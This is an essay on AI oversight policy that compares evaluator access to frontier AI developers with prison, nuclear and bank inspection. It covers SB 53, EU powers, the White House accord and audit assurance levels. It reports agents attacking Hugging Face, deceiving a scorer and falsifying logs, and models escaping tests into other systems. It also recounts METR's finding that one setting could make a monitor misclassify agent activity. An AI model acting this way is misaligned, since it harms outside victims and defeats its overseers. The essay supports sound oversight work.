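Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to let outsiders test its models. Under SB 53, a large developer's report on a new model has to describe any third-party involvement, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A company that used no outside evaluators can therefore comply by saying so. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

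Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the state Senate passed this requirement in July as one section of a large economic development bill. The House version, which passed by 148 votes to 2, does not contain it. Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on a text by early December, and the bill will fail if they don't finish by 5 January.

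The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Companies that sign the safety part of its Code agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no one suitable. The AI Office can also demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this and require access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses, and in serious cases it can restrict a model's sale in Europe or order the company to withdraw it.

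The AI Office's power to evaluate a company's model is the closest equivalent in AI oversight to the European anti-torture committee's right to enter a prison. But the Office does not make routine visits, and it would normally request documents before requesting access to the model. The EU AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Although a company cannot lawfully keep evaluators out, it therefore has good legal grounds to object if they want to publish details of what they found.

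### Would a company have had to report the July attack?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. It is not obvious that the attack counted as a "critical safety incident". The law defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
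- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

Nobody died or was hurt, so only the fourth definition could apply. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer during a test of hacking, not deception. OpenAI could still argue that fooling a scorer does not get around its controls, or that the incident did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. I think competent lawyers could disagree about whether the definition applies.

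 Either reading leaves a company to decide, at first, whether its own accident meets the definition.

The EU's rules would probably have caught more. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that the whole reporting duty depends on this definition. The Code is more specific and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and most of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal model. The AI Office has a better claim to a report because a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

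OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July. Counted from that day, the Code's deadline would have been 25 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI had admitted responsibility before either date. Reporting laws matter more for incidents without an outside victim, such as the warnings inside OpenAI in May and June, but those are the least likely to meet the Code's or California's definition.

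Anthropic also reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The public cannot use a records request to find out whether any of these companies also filed a report in California. The official response the public can see has come mostly from politicians, including the White House and the two senators who questioned OpenAI. The White House's September accord asks companies to stop their models from hacking.

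*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The simplest fix would be to count unauthorised access to other people's systems as a reportable incident, whether or not it injures anyone.

### Employees who go to officials

A law that relies on companies to report their own failures needs a way for employees to report what a company does not. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, the company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.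 Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53's special protection does not cover a researcher who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR instead of an official. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's older law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct to the government. New York also relies on its general labour law.

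The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it gives workers a power to escalate concerns similar to an inspector's. An employee or contractor can report to the authorities, who normally have three months to respond. If the authorities don't take appropriate action, the person can go public without losing the law's protection. Someone who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger can go public immediately. This is a sensible remedy when officials fail to act on a warning, but it depends on the national laws of EU countries, and most of the people who train frontier models work elsewhere.

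### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of oversight to which each company agreed:

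1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

Under the third layer, an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without assessing whether the design is good enough. The company also chooses the auditor, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. The accord comes close to confidential inspection without escalation power.

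Trump told reporters that the AI companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Nuclear utilities do something like that when their chief executives hear one another's grades, but under the accord each AI company mostly polices itself. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to discuss standards.

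In December the companies accepted some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January it should have minimum standards for its controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every date before anyone outside had examined a model.

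### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make outside scrutiny compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation. Three of them concern what outsiders get to see, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

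- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents, and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
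- Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.

The other two principles would slow the use of AI to build better AI and would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Amodei argues that voluntary promises cannot be a complete solution, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

These rules would give evaluators a legal right of entry that neither METR nor Apollo has, but would leave open how much the public learns. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that each developer engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of its risk reports, which would help inform the public. But four days after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the full version of METR's assessment. The refusal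 does not contradict the essay, since a parliamentary committee is neither an evaluator nor a regulator, but it suggests that Anthropic would like to share full assessments only with those two groups.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape regulation to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter.

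Amodei's proposal is about frontier models, and a revenue threshold like California's would exempt most small firms. Sacks would be right to object if a law put embedded evaluators into every start-up. The cost also looks manageable for the firms still covered. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took a small team less than three months, a trivial expense for a company that spends billions on computing. But an exemption would leave the downloadable models uncovered, so it would meet Sacks's objection without addressing the safety advocates' concerns.

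People who favour regulation also raise a version of this objection. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no rules are needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This version seems more serious, because the companies could accept evaluators and still influence who gets a licence, who pays the evaluators and what they may publish. Experts are also scarce enough that people move between the two sides. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Regulators in such a small field will often be assessing former colleagues, though these moves don't show that anyone acted improperly.

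A federal law is not close. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Columbia University professor Steven Cohen told Newsweek he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

### Officials who know and do nothing

California, like the EU, expects companies to tell officials things that the public will not hear. The danger is that officials then do nothing. Turkey's government kept the anti-torture committee's findings on psychiatric hospitals from patients' families for years. American nuclear regulators withheld some public warnings because the utilities already knew, which left people living near the plants uninformed even if nobody acted in bad faith.

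Officials in California may also know about a danger and be unable to do much about it. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive reports and pass them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, and lets the attorney general seek fines for violations. Neither can order a company that has filed all its paperwork to stop using a dangerous model. The EU can, so a confidential report to its regulators can lead to stronger action than one to California's.

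The case for secrecy is that companies would report less if their reports were made public. Aviation's confidential system for near misses relies on that reasoning, but pilots report to it voluntarily. A frontier developer has a legal duty to report and risks a fine if it doesn't, so publicity should deter it less. Publicity could still discourage some reports, because a company's lawyers have some freedom to decide whether an event counts as reportable, and they will use more of it if a report is likely to end up in court or in a newspaper. They may also wait until the last permitted day, even though a rough account on the second day would be more useful to officials.

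Secrecy during the first weeks is easier to justify than permanent secrecy, because the facts are still uncertain and attackers may be able to exploit a flaw that the company has not fixed. A year later, neither reason usually applies, and the main reason left is the company's wish to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of incidents, which is a modest check. The summary will have to be vague to keep companies anonymous, but even a count of incidents would be informative. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026 that their models had gone beyond their test environments, so if the first summary lists no incidents, legislators will know that either the definition of an incident is too narrow or companies are not reporting.

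## What the cases share, where they differ, and which design fits which kind of access

Red Cross delegates, nuclear inspectors and California's emergency office all learn things that the public does not. They differ in who gives them access, who reads their findings first and what they can do if nobody acts on those findings.

| Case | Source of access | Depth | First reader | Escalation power | Who can end it | Recorded result |
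|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross prison visits | Mostly consent; treaty right in wars between states | Cells, private interviews, repeat visits | Detaining authority | Public condemnation, under four conditions | Government, in practice | Success rate unknown; complaints did not stop abuse at Abu Ghraib |
| European anti-torture committee | Treaty | Any place of detention | Government | Public statement by two-thirds vote | State, by leaving the treaty | About 92% of reports published; mixed results after 12 statements |
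| UN torture subcommittee | Treaty | Any place of detention | Government | Can ask another UN committee to publish | State, in practice by obstruction | Two of four governments that obstructed visits let delegates back |
| Amnesty and Human Rights Watch | None needed | Witnesses, documents, satellite images | Public, usually after notice to the government | Publish by default | Nobody, though states can expel staff | Some political concessions; little sign of less torture |
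| US workplace safety agency | Law | Workplace inspections | Employer, then public | Fines and press releases | Government, by dropping the policy | Roughly 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces nearby |
| Nuclear industry's institute (INPO) | Membership | Weeks of data and observation | Plant's managers | Peers, insurer and regulator | Utility, at the risk of its insurance | Safer plants; INPO's share of the credit unclear |
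| AI Safety Index | None needed | Public material and a voluntary survey | Public | Publishes by default | Nobody | Little traceable effect |
| METR's four-company assessment | Consent | Internal models, raw chain of thought | Each company | Could publish, subject to redaction | Company, by silent exit | Public report without a ranking |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Consent | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | OpenAI | Could publish, subject to redaction | OpenAI | Corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motives |
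| Apollo at OpenAI | Consent | Selected models and training records | OpenAI | Can disclose terms and refusals | OpenAI | Public dispute over scope |
| US government testing (CAISI) | Consent | Models with reduced safeguards | Government | None | Developer | More than 40 evaluations; little published |
| EU AI Office | Law | Documents, models and source code | AI Office | Fines and market bans | Nobody, short of changing the law | Too new to judge |

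The European committee is probably the most instructive case for AI. It reports in confidence, yet nearly all its reports are eventually published, and most governments still admit it. An inspector can therefore keep its access even when its reports are published, if it has a legal right to enter and the government can publish a reply. The case is less helpful for a company that can refuse entry, as every developer that has admitted METR or Apollo can.

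The two most convincing estimates of cause and effect come from workplace press releases and the UN's peer reviews, both of which are public. Nobody can calculate a success rate for the Red Cross or CAISI, because researchers can't see enough of their confidential work. Publicity may therefore look more effective only because its results are easier to measure.

### An example with invented numbers

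Suppose a developer has 100 serious safety problems. The figures in this example are invented only to show the trade-offs between the designs.

| Design | Problems found | Share of those fixed | Chance that access lasts | Expected number fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting from outside | 20 | 90% | Not needed | 18 |
| Silent inspection | 80 | 50% | 100% | 40 |
| Inspection with escalation power, by consent | 80 | 70% | 80% | 44.8 |
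| Inspection with escalation power, by law | 80 | 70% | 100% | 56 |

Silent inspection beats public reporting here even though the developer ignores half of what the inspector finds. The two designs would do equally well if the developer fixed only 18 of the inspector's 80 findings, or 22.5 per cent.

Escalation power would raise the total to 56 problems fixed if the developer stayed. A one-in-five chance that the developer withdraws before the inspector finds anything lowers the expected total to 44.8. Escalation still gets more problems fixed than silence unless the chance of withdrawal reaches about 29 per cent. If an inspector who lost access turned to public reporting and got 18 problems fixed that way, the expected total would rise to 48.4.

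The ranking changes if the arrangement has to last. Suppose 100 new problems appear each year, and the developer has a one-in-five chance each year of leaving for good. With no outside reporting to fall back on, the expected number of problems fixed under a voluntary evaluator with escalation power drops to about 36 in the second year and 29 in the third, while the silent inspector still gets 40 fixed each year. Such an evaluator may therefore do well in a pilot but badly as a permanent institution.

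A legal right of entry restores the total to 56 only if the inspector still finds as many problems. Staff may say less to someone their employer did not invite. If the inspector found fewer than about 57 of the 100 problems, the legal right would produce a worse result than silent inspection.

The ranking depends most on the gap between 80 problems found inside and 20 found outside. If outsiders could find 45, public reporting would rank above silence. Outsiders could plausibly find that many in a model that anyone can download, but no outsider could have seen the warnings inside OpenAI in May and June 2026.

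The example also counts problems at only one company, so it probably undervalues publication by leaving out any effect on other companies, like that of the workplace press releases. Outsiders would never see the silent inspector's fix rate, so they could not tell if it were 20 per cent instead of the assumed 50, which would make silent inspection the worst of the four designs.

### Where the comparison with prisons breaks down

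A prisoner can describe recent abuse by guards, wants it to stop, and may suffer if the guards find out who talked. The Red Cross's case for keeping its findings confidential depends heavily on this risk of retaliation. Confidentiality at an AI company can protect employees and users in a similar way, but much of it, such as an evaluator's agreement to keep a training method secret, protects the company's commercial position instead.

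A model's account of itself also differs from testimony as evidence. Its chain of thought may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the model may act differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires testing methods that minimise the risk of deception, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. Logs can be unreliable too, because companies may not keep them and agents can falsify them, as some did during the Hugging Face incident.

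Evaluators have an advantage over prison inspectors because they can run the same copy of a model thousands of times and change one condition to see what happens. They can do this only if the developer has kept the copy and lets them use it.

Inspection can also cause the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during hacking tests run with reduced safeguards by outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute. AI evaluators therefore need a secure test environment as well as a right of access, unlike Red Cross delegates, whose prison visits are unlikely to cause an escape.

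Unlike prisons, frontier developers have competitors, and what an evaluator remembers can be valuable to them. Other industries have found partial solutions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that lawyers in patent cases read a company's source code on secured computers and may not take copies away. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an embedded assessor could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

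Like the Red Cross, AI evaluators depend on those they inspect, but they have fewer protections. No treaty gives them access, and each new agreement with a developer can bring back an old restriction. Five weeks after its four-company report, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve.

The other large difference is that AI systems change much faster than prisons. A report on a prison may still be useful two years later because the building and many of the staff are the same, but a developer can give an agent new tools or relax a filter in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks, so an inspector who visited an AI company once a year would mostly describe systems that had since been changed or replaced.

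Bank supervision and nuclear regulation, both backed by law, offer better models for this part of the job. According to Charnock and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

### Access to the organisation

Inspecting a developer's staff, documents and safety procedures is the part of an AI evaluator's work most like a prison visit. In both, people know things that no document records and may suffer for saying them.

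In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR found that changing one setting could make the software misclassify an agent's activity, making the monitors much less likely to check it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

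An assessor without inside access would almost certainly have missed this flaw. One with access who published immediately could have shown others how to avoid the monitors, and one who never published would have left the public trusting a flawed system. A mixed design fits best. The assessor keeps interviews and technical details confidential, gives the company time to make repairs, and then publishes what was wrong and whether the repair worked.

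Interviews need more protection than OpenAI's pilot gives them. Assessors should choose whom to talk to, as Red Cross delegates do, and should be able to publish what several employees have told them independently without the company's attestation. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to tell on-site assessors about concerns they have not raised with managers, but warn that staff may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the assessors can't see.

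A continuous presence would help with the second problem, because people find it harder to stay on their best behaviour for a year than for six weeks. But assessors who spend every day with a company's engineers may start to see things their way. Charnock et al. suggest that the assessors' colleagues outside the company should periodically review the findings.

A promise of confidentiality also may not protect documents from a court order. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Without legal protection, a court could order the same for an assessor's notes from a confidential interview.

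### Access to model internals

The case for confidentiality is stronger here because the evidence itself may be valuable to thieves and rivals. To understand that a model learned to cheat, the public does not need its weights or the exact training task that taught it to, but other experts need enough detail to judge whether the evaluator's method was sound.

Purely public oversight works only for models with downloadable weights, which outsiders can study without the developer's permission. For closed models, evaluators should work in the developer's secure environment and publish their conclusions, methods and level of access. A second group of experts should check the confidential evidence. This group makes the design slower and more expensive, but without it readers have to rely on one evaluator's technical judgment, which others might dispute.

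Evaluators should also keep their tests secret from developers, who could otherwise tune their models to them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes progress on this. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote of one evaluation that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and the secure computation for a confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute. The problem is only partly solved, because running a fixed set of questions in secret is much easier than hiding an open-ended study of a model's activations.

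Unreleased models need a separate publication rule. Transluce is not allowed to publish results from OpenAI's internal-only models, although a board committee will see them. A delay would protect a product launch as well as a ban does. The evaluator could publish its conclusions when the model is released, or after six months if it has not been released by then. Six months is too long to wait when the danger is serious, so the evaluator should be free to tell a regulator immediately.

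### Access to incident data

A confidential system like NASA's suits near misses that only the developer knows about. But once an incident harms someone outside the company, or an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, an investigator should publish an account of it.

The developer can't be the only one to decide which route an incident takes. Charnock and colleagues point out that many events that should trigger a review are visible only inside the company, so evaluators depend on it to report them accurately and on time. An embedded assessor with continuous access to incident logs could check the developer's decision. The assessor would also already have a contract, a workspace and some knowledge of the systems when something went wrong. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had to agree on terms after the attack on Hugging Face and learn the data as they worked.

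Whichever route applies, the developer should preserve logs, the agents' reasoning, and a usable copy of the model from the start. Investigators should have the raw records and choose excerpts for readers. The excerpts can omit users' private conversations and working attack methods. A limit on the number of excerpts, like OpenAI's limit of thirty, is harder to defend because it is unrelated to how sensitive each passage is.

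### What to publish every time

Four things can come out in every case without exposing a witness or a trade secret:

- **The terms.** Readers need to know who chose the questions, who paid, how long the work lasted and what the company could remove.
- **Refusals.** The evaluator should list the access it asked for and did not get, with the company's reason.
- **Conclusions.** These should include how confident the evaluator is, what it could not assess and whether redactions removed important evidence.
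- **Unfixed problems after a deadline.** If the company has not repaired a serious fault in, for example, 90 days, the evaluator should disclose that the fault exists, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The fourth item would give outsiders a rough view of the fix rate, which silent inspection hides. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend detailed public reports, at least every quarter, that list any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. They would also send serious or unresolved concerns to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if all else fails.

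A programme cannot both publish its terms and let companies leave silently. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses as one way to reassure nervous developers, and METR may have needed one to recruit four companies for a first attempt. In a regular programme, a company that leaves should be able to protect its secrets but not hide its departure.

### The January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing

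Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for combining deep access with public conclusions. Private auditors would examine whole companies, under public supervision, and state how much confidence each audit deserves. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to head OpenAI's policy research and now runs AVERI, an organisation that launched in the same month as the proposal.

It defines four AI Assurance Levels. The cost estimates are very uncertain, as are the dates for the higher levels.

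| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus some documents | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2: Moderate | Months; some access to internals, safety records and staff across the company | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
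| 3: High | Several years; full access to internals and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. By the fourth, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them, and the standard of proof is close to what rival states would want from an arms control treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at the first level.

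The proposal requires auditing the company because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead readers about the overall danger. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model, so an excellent audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed most of the problem. Certificates would also lapse or drop to a lower level when a material change made the old findings unreliable.

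The board would get the full report, and other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public summary would cover the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would attest that the summary is fair. An arbitrator, or later a standard-setting body, would settle disputes over redactions. This would improve on the 2026 pilots, in which an evaluator who lost an argument over redaction could complain but not appeal to anyone outside the company's structure.

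Level two should have been feasible by the middle of 2026, according to the paper's timetable. The terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI looked similar to level two, but the pilot falls well short of it if the access was as narrow as Apollo says. The delay seems to be due more to companies' unwillingness than to technical limits.

### Objections to auditing and to mixed designs

The most familiar worry is how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent, as examples of the risk when auditors depend on a few large clients. Their plan forbids payment that depends on the result and would limit how much an auditor earns from any one company. Other fields often set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees, which is hard to meet when there are only a few frontier developers.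 The plan requires funding from outside the audited company only from level three, although it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Outside funding should be required from level one, because an auditor can be lenient with a client at any level.

A deeper objection is that auditors have no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Auditors may then check a company mainly against its own promises, which rewards companies that promise little. Laws can reproduce the problem, because an audit of legal compliance can be only as demanding as the law's requirements. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, under which large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it.

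Cotra's argument that it is too early to rely on auditors' conclusions is strongest here. Auditing is more reliable for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a monitor covers every agent it should or whether managers followed their own release procedure. For other questions, publishing as much evidence as possible matters more than the stated assurance level.

Readers may also mistake a weak audit for a strong one. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with people who think a clean opinion rules out fraud. A developer could similarly advertise a level-one audit as proof of safety. Stating the level helps only readers who know the scale, and few customers would look up what level one leaves out.

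The shortage of qualified people is a more serious objection than cost, because people who spend months inside one company can't examine another during that time.

In mixed designs, an evaluator that wants access again next year has a reason not to use its escalation power, and better contracts won't remove that reason. In the invented example, the fix rate would then fall from 70 per cent back towards 50, while the public still believed that the evaluator would raise the alarm. This could be worse than an inspection that the public knows is confidential, because it gives false reassurance.

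The best answer is to take the decision to publish away from the evaluator. Twenty European states have agreed in advance to publish every report by the anti-torture committee, so the committee does not have to press for the release of each one. A contract or a law could likewise make publication automatic when a company misses the deadline for fixing a problem. The company could still refuse to renew a voluntary contract, but it could not blame the evaluator for choosing to publish.

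Automatic publication might make staff and managers more guarded from the first day. Carver and Handley's results give some reason to doubt a large effect, but a company with trade secrets has more to hide than a well-run prison.

Voluntary schemes also put the companies that join at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues observe that a developer that admits assessors takes on legal and reputational risks that one that refuses can avoid. This disadvantage grows as assessors publish more, so the strongest mixed designs are the least likely to last if participation is voluntary. Requiring every frontier developer by law to admit assessors would remove the disadvantage, but legislators would then set the terms, and a badly written law could fix access at a level that assessors have already found inadequate.
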